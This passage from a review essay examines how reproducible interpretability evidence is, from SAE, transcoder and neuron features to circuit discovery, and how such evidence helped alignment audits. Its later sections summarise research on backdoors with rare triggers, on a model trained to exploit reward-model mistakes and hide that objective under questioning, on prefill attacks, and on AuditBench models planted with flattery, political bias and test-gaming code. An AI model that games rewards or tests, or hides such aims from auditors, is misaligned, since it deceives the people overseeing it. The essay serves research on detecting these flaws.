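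The recurring region is very large, which limits its use to an auditor. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and by the team's measure the unstable features spread over roughly 450 to 500 of them (stable features spread over about 620). A random subspace of 460 dimensions would capture about 60 percent of a typical feature. An auditor can therefore infer little from the finding about a subspace of two or three dimensions, such as the one the auditor in the invented example might name.

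Lim and colleagues studied the features that do recur. A match could be misleading if the second SAE just had some direction in the same crowded region, so they compared when matched features were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched features and at most 0.03 for each feature's second-best match. This suggests that the stable features were much the same from run to run, rather than arbitrary directions in a shared subspace. The result doesn't count against the subspace explanation for unstable features, because those have no match to compare.

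They also found that an auditor can often predict from a single SAE which features will recur. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Using six such statistics, their classifier ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87 percent of the time. The share of features that recur depends heavily on the settings. In their SAEs on Pythia 70M, 64 percent of features were stable when 64 were active at a time, but only 3 percent were when 256 were active.

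### Rare features and hidden triggers

An auditor could reasonably ignore the unstable features on ordinary text, but safety work often concerns behaviour that ordinary text does not bring out. For example, a *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a rare string of characters. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors (2026)* points out that standard evaluation sets may not include the trigger.

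The masking test has this limitation too, because it averages over ordinary text. Switching off a feature that is active on one token in a million could completely change the model's answer there but barely change the average. A feature that responds to a trigger string would also resemble the unstable group, because it would be rare and tied to the spelling of words. There is therefore a real risk that a new seed would replace the features a backdoor depends on.

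This is an inference, because Gerasimov and colleagues planted no triggers. Song and colleagues give it some support. In their SAEs, features active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group, although the rarest group had only 127 features. However, most features that respond to word fragments are presumably harmless, and training may make a backdoor affect the activations so strongly that every SAE learns a feature for it. A trigger may also be far rarer than a typical unstable feature, which is active about once in 550 tokens. If the SAE's training text never contains the trigger, there may be no feature for it in any catalogue.

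Researchers could settle this by training one model organism to misbehave when a rare string appears in the prompt and another to misbehave under a condition with no fixed wording, such as a user being in a hurry. For each, they would train perhaps 20 SAEs from different seeds, on text that contains the trigger often, rarely or never. In each SAE they would find the feature that best separates prompts with the trigger from the same prompts without it. They would then compare that feature's reappearance probability with that of harmless features that are active equally often.

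Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is the design in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented? (2026)*, which compares clean and altered models, each with and without the trigger, to isolate the effect of the alteration and the trigger together. The second is to switch the feature off and see whether the bad behaviour stops. In *LLM Forensics (2026)*, the features that detected a trigger were consistently different from those that controlled the behaviour.

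If trigger features recurred in nearly every SAE, there would be little reason to worry about one catalogue missing them. But if their reappearance probability were 0.05, one catalogue would miss a given trigger feature 95 percent of the time, and ten independent catalogues would all miss it about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

### Making catalogues more stable

Choosing a different kind of SAE can make features more repeatable. In the GPT-2 experiments, the older design with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features. But its reconstructions captured only 83 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 percent for a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features.

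Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this loss by pooling the features of several SAEs. They removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance probabilities as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Pooling makes a catalogue easier to reproduce by discarding the features that few seeds find, so an auditor looking for rare triggers should keep those features as a separate list of leads.

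In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights. Among features still in use, the share that recurred under a strict rule rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent, but the penalty left about 90 percent of the features dead. Jedryszek and Crook suspect much of the benefit came from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

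A method from May 2026 seems to avoid both drawbacks. Suppose an activation is exactly s times a feature's decoder direction v. Ignoring offsets, the encoder multiplies the activation by the feature's weights w and gets s(w·v), which equals the correct strength s only if w·v = 1. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and for many features w·v ends up near zero. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) rewrite the encoder so that w·v is always 1. Their SAEs had almost no dead features, generally reconstructed activations better, and agreed more closely across seeds. They tested the method only on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

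In 2025 Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed a solution, *archetypal* SAEs, in which every direction must be a weighted average of reference points taken from the data (a relaxed version allows small departures). Archetypal SAEs agreed unusually well with each other when retrained. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung object that all the runs started from the same decoder directions, so their dictionaries were identical before training. They distinguish *stability*, meaning two runs agree at the end, from *stabilisation*, meaning runs with different starting points move closer together.

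When archetypal SAEs started from random points on Pythia 160M, their dictionaries did converge, but more slowly than those of ordinary SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance between nearest features (one minus the cosine) was 0.35, against 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Ordinary SAEs that started from the shared reference points also agreed with each other better than the archetypal ones did.

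This is strong evidence that the shared start, not the archetypal constraint, produced the agreement in these tests. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of one language model and one class of images, but their distinction applies to any claim of stability. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed, so some of the agreement between those SAEs may also come from their shared start.

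### The same method on a random network

A feature can recur and have a good label without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, training SAEs on the resulting networks, and scoring automatically written labels for the features. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores were similar to those for trained models.

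A random network still receives meaningful text, and the same word tends to produce similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a particular word, and a language model can label it accurately. When the researchers replaced every token's input with fresh random noise, the label scores fell to about chance. They also found a difference that the scores had not reflected. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

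Averaging label scores over a whole catalogue can also mislead, because it gives every feature equal weight, however much of the activation that feature accounts for. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features accounting for the largest share of activation were harder to interpret than the rest and more often had near-duplicates.

Checking whether features reappear across runs distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than checking their labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although labels could still score highly. A high reappearance probability is therefore better evidence than a plausible label, but it does not replace an intervention.

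The auditor who found "feature 4217, pleasing the grader" could run the same control on a copy of the assistant with random weights. If the feature responds mainly to the word "grade", a similar entry may well appear there. If it does, the feature would not be evidence that training had taught the assistant to please anyone.

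## Experiments that compare different methods

A transcoder learns its features from data, starting from random directions, whereas a neuron's directions are part of the model. If a transcoder learns the same directions as the neurons, the choice of random seed can't explain the match. The frequency of these matches is therefore a good test of whether networks have natural units.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

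In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the underlying Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters.

A neuron in these models has two sets of input weights. They measure how far the input to the MLP block points in two different directions, which gives two numbers, u and g. The neuron's own activation is then

a = σ(g) × u

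The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so g works as a gate. When the gate is open, a can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on u. The neuron multiplies a by a fixed output direction and adds the result to the residual stream. Different inputs produce strong positive and strong negative activations, which have opposite effects, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units. The input direction is the sum of the two sets of weights for one unit and their difference for the other.

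Like a neuron, a transcoder feature has an input direction, in its encoder, and an output direction, in its decoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski call it a *neuron feature* if both directions have a cosine similarity above a cutoff, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of the same neuron. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features formed a cluster separate from the other features.

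Neuron features are a minority of the entries but account for much of the activity in late layers. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they made up 6 percent of the dictionary and 58 percent of all feature activations. At the same depth in Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 83 percent. In the other models, their share of activations ranged from 38 to 74 percent.

They also recur more reliably. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and the two in each pair differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

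| Features in the dictionary | Recur with another seed | Match a neuron | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the 22,000 recurring features are close in number to the layer's neurons if each neuron is counted twice (20,480). However, fewer than half of those features match a neuron, so the similar totals are weaker evidence of a connection than they seem.

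Shabalin and Piotrowski also write that only neuron features recur across seeds, but their counts support a weaker claim. At every dictionary size, at least 88 percent of the neuron features recurred. In the largest dictionary, only about 1 percent of the other features recurred, but there are so many of these that they make up just over half of all recurring features. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found many recurring features that weren't neuron features in a second transcoder design, and they have not worked out what those features are.

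The share of activity that comes from neuron features also depends on the transcoder. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, these features produced 64 percent of activations in one of Google's public transcoders, but 13 to 25 percent in the ones Shabalin and Piotrowski trained for the seed test. They acknowledge that both the transcoder's design and the cutoff affect the result.

The remaining features may rarely recur partly because training hardly changes them. In the TopK transcoders, the median cosine between a non-neuron feature's final encoder direction and its random starting direction was 0.48. For neuron features it was close to zero, so they kept almost nothing of their starting directions. Starting directions differ between seeds, and many non-neuron features keep part of theirs. In a transcoder of the other design, however, most of the features still in use had moved far from their starting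 directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

The choice of starting point can also produce matches. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder at the neurons' own directions, the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to at least one neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent. Brzozowski and Chung found the same problem with archetypal SAEs, where matches that came from a shared starting point looked like shared discoveries. The matches in the seed test are better evidence because those transcoders started at random.

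### Whether matching features compute the same thing

Two units can have similar directions and still behave differently, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The *Jacobian* is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The cosine similarity between the MLP's Jacobian and the whole transcoder's was about 0.3. It was the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features together.

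This suggests that features without a matching neuron add little to the transcoder's imitation of the layer's computation. The test somewhat favours neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, and a feature that copies a neuron reproduces one of those terms. But a feature that combined several neurons could also raise the score, and few seem to have done so. The score of 0.3 is also low, so even the complete transcoder responds to small changes quite differently from the layer it imitates.

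A larger intervention gave stronger evidence. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in a single layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features matching those neurons, and removing the features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94 to 31 percent. Other features wrote to the same small subspace, but none had a strong effect. In this case, the two methods identified matching units and gave similar results when researchers removed them.

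### Concepts without a neuron of their own

Transcoders find things that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and looked for the feature that best detected each one. For 76 percent of the phrases, the text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero.

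Detectors built from neurons still ranked text with the phrase above text with only one of its words 98.8 percent of the time, so the neurons contained the information even though no single neuron was dedicated to it. Transcoders do not always have features for such phrases either. On Qwen 3 4B, one transcoder design had a dedicated feature for 22 percent of the phrases, and another had one for 3 percent.

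In another example, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". It had no neuron for red at layer 22 and activated three neurons that each also had other roles. The transcoder combined between two and four neurons into features that responded specifically to red. A model's tendency to please its grader might similarly come from several neurons, none of them dedicated to it. An auditor who searched only a list of neurons could then miss it.

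It is less clear how much the model itself uses the extra features. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B with their most active neurons, plus a trained linear correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than replacing the layers with transcoders did. But the transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately, so part of what they captured made little difference to the predictions. Without the correction, the neurons did worse on both measures. An auditor who finds a feature that only the transcoder has should therefore treat it as a lead until an intervention confirms that the model uses it.

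### The case for neurons as the stable unit

Three publications from October and November 2026 argue that neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. They rest on different measurements.

In an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates how many jobs neurons have in the language model Qwen3-32B. Preliminary audits suggest that about 90 percent of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of one neuron) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that many neurons seem to mix several jobs because one job has widened step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had supplied much of the early evidence that neurons are hard to interpret.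 With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

In Goodfire's more systematic companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they considered raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. They then traced what activates each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model given only a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion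 tokens.

Shone and Dunlap focused on what a neuron contributes to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron could still respond to many unrelated inputs and be consistent with this result, as long as it contributed one concept each time. A neuron's output also meant roughly the same thing at most layers of the model. In a companion post, they used neurons for detection and auditing.

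These results, together with Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits made of neurons need no more units than circuits made of SAE features, are strong evidence that neurons are useful units. They do not show that a list of neurons is complete or that its labels are correct.

### Limits of the case for neurons

Few learned features correspond to individual neurons in early layers. These neuron features were almost absent from the first layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and became common only around the middle of each network. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic. An auditor could not assume that an early-layer feature corresponds to a neuron.

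Most of the favourable results also concern strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten passages for each of two units and asked which unit a new passage belonged to. With the passages that activated the units most strongly, the model scored about as well for neurons as for transcoder features. Its scores fell noticeably further for neurons than for features when the passages came from the whole range of activation. Cammarata notes that the 90 percent figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one job.

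Goodfire's 2.9 percent is an average over text, so it could hide activations that matter only when a rare trigger appears, as could the masking tests on SAE features. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a broader version of this concern. Because interpretability is most useful for explaining behaviour nobody expected, testingthewaters asks for tests on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), nonsense text, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

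The size of the effect is also in dispute. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, whose MLP layers contain many small blocks called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. One shared expert is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched when they switched neurons off. According to inneratom-ai, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons, not 8 percent, if the shared expert is counted. inneratom-ai tested 17 models without experts and six with them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons per token to stay within the same loss, compared with 14,000 for the smallest. Circuits built from neurons may still be readable at that size, but a person could not read them all.

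The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends to it, and those may already be similar. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's groups. This check has not yet covered the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. All 13 of Shabalin and Piotrowski's main transcoders come from models without experts, although they note that most leading open models have experts.

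Finally, even when the unit is fixed, its label can depend on the labelling method. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes the name "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatically written description covers the text that activates it but doesn't mention John. Labelling neurons by their outputs instead of their inputs would therefore put this one under a different heading. Goodfire's 95 percent figure doesn't rule out this kind of error, because telling relevant text from random text is easier than telling it from text on a closely related subject.

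### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Researchers can agree on a network's units and still disagree about how those units work together. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in a tiny network, each of which reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Researchers have since found similar disagreement in language models.

To look for a circuit, an analyst treats the model as a graph. The nodes are usually MLP blocks and *attention heads*, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. The *edges* carry one component's output to another. The analyst replaces the signal along an edge with one from an altered input, and drops the edge if the model's answer hardly changes. Faster methods estimate this effect from gradients without testing each edge. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) showed that small changes to the data or settings can produce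 very different circuits in GPT-2 small.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how this instability would affect an official document. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe their systems' general logic. A circuit could supply part of that description, but only if another competent analyst would have submitted a compatible one.

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the same kind of task as the earlier example about Anna, Tom and the coin. The experiment varied seven choices, including how to score the edges, what to replace a removed signal with, how to measure success and how small to make the circuit. Every option came from a published implementation, and together the options gave 15,840 combinations, or *specifications*. Mahale registered the plan before the main run. For 8,279 specifications, no circuit met the rule for choosing a size. The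 other 7,561 yielded a claim.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about two things: whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. There are nine possible claims of this kind. If N is the number of specifications and n_c of them yield claim c, the chance that two specifications disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

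The result was 73.2 percent. The most common claim, found in 41.1 percent of specifications, was that the behaviour depends on early layers and is distributed. The second most common, found in 28.5 percent, was that it depends on late layers and is sparse. An official could not tell from one analyst's report that another competent analyst might have located the same behaviour at the other end of the model.

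Part of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which largely depends on the analyst's settings. Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, but 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Among random circuits of matching size, 38.2 percent of pairs disagreed, so the methods were finding something real about the model. Standardising how analysts measure success, the most influential of the seven choices, still left 59.4 percent of pairs disagreeing on the original two-part claim.

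### The filability rule

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such a claim is stable enough to file. The analyst first lists all the defensible specifications and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. The next step is to find π*, the share of specifications that yield the most common claim:

π* = max n_c / N

The claim is *filable* at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 0.20, at least 80 percent of specifications must yield the same claim, but only 41.1 percent did. Mahale also tried simpler wording for people affected by an automated decision. Even with only two possible claims, 72.9 percent of specifications yielded the more common one.

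The rule is practical because a regulator needn't decide which settings are correct. But it measures agreement between methods, and they can agree because they all share a flaw. The result also depends on who chooses the specifications, since adding many poor ones could make a sound claim fail and leaving out inconvenient ones could make a weak claim pass.

Mahale's pool shows how much the list of circuits matters. About a third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 edges, and circuits that small gave the right answer about half the time. Pairs of ten-edge circuits yielded different claims 45 percent of the time, while circuits with 5,000 or more edges all yielded the same claim. An analyst who required a circuit to perform the task well would discard many of the small ones.

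The study also covers only one small model and one task, and all its methods come from one software library and one family of gradient-based techniques. Mahale planned to repeat the study on Pythia 160M but had not done so when the paper appeared. The 73.2 percent figure is therefore a warning about a common way of working, not an estimate of how often interpretability claims in general would fail.

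### Different circuits that compute the same thing

Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The input is five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The team ran the task with words from four frequency ranges, from rare to common, and with a mixture. They extracted three circuits for each of five Pythia models in each of these five conditions, 75 in all.

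Two circuits for the same frequency range shared 79 percent of their combined edges in the smallest model but only 39 percent in the largest. Circuits for different ranges shared slightly less, from 76 percent in the smallest model down to 37 percent in the largest. Repeating the extraction on words of the same frequency therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to words of a different frequency. A researcher who had extracted only one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily have taken the difference between them as evidence that the largest model handles those words differently.

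Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They kept only the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, these edges recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuit's performance.

They also examined the edges found in only one condition. These edges could not perform the task by themselves, but adding them to the edges common to all five conditions improved accuracy. The improvement on other frequency ranges was 81 to 97 percent as large as on the range where the edges were found, so edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

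In the most direct test, the team took the activation at the final position from a run with words of one frequency and inserted it into a run with words of another frequency. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94 percent of the time, and this rate was almost the same whether or not the two runs used the same frequency range.

To check that the tests could detect different mechanisms, the team also trained small networks to use two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. The tests correctly showed a difference in the six networks where direct interventions had already established that the rules used different components. A second language task, subject-verb agreement, gave the same pattern as copying.

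An auditor could use these tests on a model that might behave differently during evaluation. If circuits from evaluation prompts and ordinary prompts have different edges, that alone is weak evidence of two mechanisms. The auditor should first extract a circuit twice from the same kind of prompt to see how much the edges vary. Swapping activations between the two kinds of prompt would then show whether the difference affects what the model does.

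*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, however, presents evidence that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits, which would mean that no single circuit explains a task in all its forms. The paper describes variation between individual samples as largely benign. Makou and colleagues kept the form of the prompt fixed, so their result doesn't extend to rephrasing. They also studied circuits made of whole heads and blocks, and didn't test whether circuits built from SAE or transcoder features are interchangeable.

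### Where the methods agree

Mahale argues that the 7,561 circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of examples, but *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Knowing which examples one circuit got right was therefore almost no help in predicting which ones another would get right.

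This is a serious objection to treating the circuits as equivalent, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for the task. Circuits that are right only half the time may have lost most of the real mechanism, and two fragments of it can fail in unrelated ways. Among larger circuits, agreement rose to 92 percent while kappa stayed below 0.05. But when two circuits are nearly always right, kappa depends on a few errors, and different ways of replacing the removed signals could produce different errors. In the four larger models that Makou and colleagues used, each circuit kept at least 80 percent of the original accuracy, and pairs agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples.

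The choice of tool may explain some of the contrast. Makou and colleagues mainly used ACDC, which tests edges by intervention, but they also tried EAP-IG, a gradient-based method from the same family as Mahale's. With as many edges as the ACDC circuits, the EAP-IG circuits answered at most 15 percent of examples correctly in the four larger models, and they needed up to five times as many edges to recover half the original model's accuracy. The two methods' circuits shared only 28 to 60 percent of their combined edges. Yet neither method's circuits did substantially better on the word frequencies they were extracted from. Both methods therefore supported the same conclusion about the computation.

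The methods agree more on components than on connections. Earlier researchers had explained copying with two kinds of attention head. One attends to the previous token, and the other uses that information to find an earlier match and copy what came next. Makou and colleagues found that the vast majority of this mechanism's connections were among the edges common to all conditions.

But agreement about components is a weaker claim. In the largest model, the connections common to all conditions gave an accuracy of only 12 percent by themselves. Restoring every outgoing connection of the same components raised it by 85 percentage points. Many researchers test circuits in this more permissive way, which can make an incomplete list of connections look nearly complete. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers must specify the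 level at which they compare circuits, because the measured overlap changes with it.

A vaguer claim isn't necessarily more stable. Mahale's specifications gave conflicting results even about "early layers", which is about as coarse as a claim about a circuit can be. Agreement held up best on measured effects. Removing the addition neurons, or the features that match them, damages addition, and activations from rare and common words can replace each other when the model copies. Among single units, agreement was good for strongly active neurons in late layers and poor for most other learned features. Agreement was worst on the exact edges of circuits, even when the circuits did the same job.

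## What feature evidence contributed to alignment audits

A catalogue entry can still be useful to an auditor even if no other run would reproduce it, provided it leads to something the auditor can check without the catalogue. Audits of model organisms can show whether this happens because the models' flaws are known.

### A planted objective and four teams

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up such an audit with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The flaw they planted in it concerned the *reward model*, a network that imitates human ratings and scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model that has learned about these mistakes could aim for high scores at its users' expense.

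The team invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and marking down answers that advise seeing a doctor. The team then generated news articles, abstracts and company memos that presented these mistakes as the findings of a University of Oxford study, and trained the model on them. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the 52.

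The finished model also exploited the other five, although no training had rewarded it for that. It even exploited mistakes it had only just read about. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which described a new preference, such as a liking for blocks of code, and attributed it either to reward models or to others, such as mathematicians. When the model then answered a question about a different article, it followed the preference more often if the article had attributed it to reward models. Marks and colleagues concluded that the model had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models like. They also trained it to hide this objective under questioning.

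Four teams that knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd habits to its knowledge of reward-model mistakes and list more than 90 percent of those mistakes. Three teams received 4.5 million pieces of training text, one in 10,000 of which was an invented document. The table shows how long each team took to find those documents.

| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
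|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Failed after 14+ | Failed after 70+ |

These times are weak evidence of how much SAEs help. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, but a member in New York found the documents before most colleagues in California had woken up, so the organisers made that researcher a separate team. The other team with SAEs took longer than the team without them.

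### How features led to the documents

The Team 1 researcher gave the model a sentence based on the game's instructions: "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The researcher then checked the features active on the final full stop, strongest first. After almost 200 features, the researcher reached one for mistakes in reward models, and the passages that activated it most were the invented documents. The same feature ranked much higher on the word "behaviors", so the researcher would have had far fewer features to check by choosing that word.

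Team 2's search took more steps. Its members noticed the model's odd habits in conversation, such as recommending a film at the end of an unrelated answer, and found a feature that was active when the model changed the subject like this. They then examined features with similar decoder directions. One was active on text in angle brackets, and its example passages included training samples in which the organisers had accidentally left the model's private notes. Only 44 of about 70,000 samples had this error.

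The notes gave the team the idea for a *prefill attack*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The attack brought out more strange behaviour. The team put everything it had found into a single prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt led the team to the documents.

Team 3 had no SAEs and relied on prefill attacks. It started the model's answers with words suggesting a hidden notepad and read hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models or an Oxford study, and a search for those words would have found the documents immediately. But the team had found one slightly earlier by searching for a fictional person's name that happened to recur in the data.

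Teams 1 and 2 each used a feature to get from a prompt to a set of training passages, and then used the passages to decide what to ask. The feature's label didn't have to be correct, because a feature labelled "news about AI research" would have worked just as well if the auditor had opened its examples. But the feature had to rank high enough for someone to reach it, and its label had to look interesting enough for them to open it. The two teams made the discovery through different features, so it didn't depend on either feature being one of the model's natural units.

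The final conclusion did not depend on the label either. Once the teams knew about the supposed study, they could ask the model about the mistakes and search the training data for more. The organisers had already checked that the model could list all 52 mistakes when asked about the study by name.

### Whether a simple search would have worked

At first, Marks and colleagues thought the SAE had revealed something the model knew but was hiding. They then entered Team 1's sentence into a *semantic search*, which uses a small language model to find texts similar in meaning to a query. The 20th result was an invented document.

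This weakens the case for SAEs in two ways. First, a small model that needs much less compute could have done Team 1's job with no access to the model under audit. Second, the search must have worked because the sentence and the documents were both about AI behaviour, and the SAE feature may have responded to the same similarity. If so, the feature would be little evidence of the model's aims.

Further tests were more favourable to SAEs. Semantic search usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation in which the assistant put chocolate in an unsuitable recipe. Features about reward-model mistakes were active on such examples even though the text never mentioned reward models. They were also active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Across 100 ordinary questions, 83 of the SAE's million features were active on this marker more than 90 percent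 of the time, and two of these concerned reward-model mistakes.

This is better evidence that the model connected its behaviour with what it had learned about reward models. But Marks and colleagues already knew the answer when they ran these tests, and they thought to examine the marker only after noticing a relevant feature there. An auditor without that knowledge might not have known which of the 83 features mattered.

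The team also strengthened or weakened one feature at a time and measured how much more or less likely the odd behaviour became. Features about reward-model mistakes ranked near the top, but only when the team made large changes and ignored the direction of the effect. For some behaviours, strengthening the feature made the behaviour less likely, and the team couldn't explain why. So the features were connected to the behaviour, but didn't simply cause it.

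The SAE's training text also mattered. During the game, the teams' SAEs were trained on 96.6 percent pretraining text, with the rest from later training. To the researchers' surprise, SAEs trained only on pretraining text had clearer features for reward-model mistakes. An auditor could therefore miss a good lead because of a choice of training text that seems harmless.

### AuditBench

One model and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the test repeatable by using 56 models and replacing the human auditors with an AI agent.

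The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The team used two methods to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the resulting models not to confess to it, which gives four models per behaviour.

The team compared 13settings. In one, the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could only talk to the model, and in each of the others it could also use one of 12 tools. The team ran the agent 16 times on every model in every setting. After each investigation the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

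With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs (an earlier blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37 percent). The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent, and none of them used the model's internals. In each, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and collects the replies for the agent to read. One tool has the target model continue raw text, another has it write the user's messages, and the third uses prefill attacks. When the agent had to write each prompt itself, the same techniques did no better than conversation.

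SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model, with some exceptions. In one, the planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. Feature labels about AI governance and criticism of government had prompted it to ask about AI policy. Other tools did better. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two prompt-writing tools, and in 14 with *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

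The result was different for the model that wrote code to fit the tests. One feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, was very close to the planted behaviour. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked whether the model was writing the expected answers into its code.

In the earlier audit, Teams 1 and 2 could open a feature and read passages from the model's own training data. The AuditBench agent received only labels, so a label had to suggest the right hypothesis by itself. The labels came from a public SAE that Goodfire had made for the original Llama, before anyone planted a behaviour in it. AuditBench is a fair test of reading feature labels, but a less complete test of what a skilled auditor could do with a catalogue.

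### From a tool's output to a conclusion

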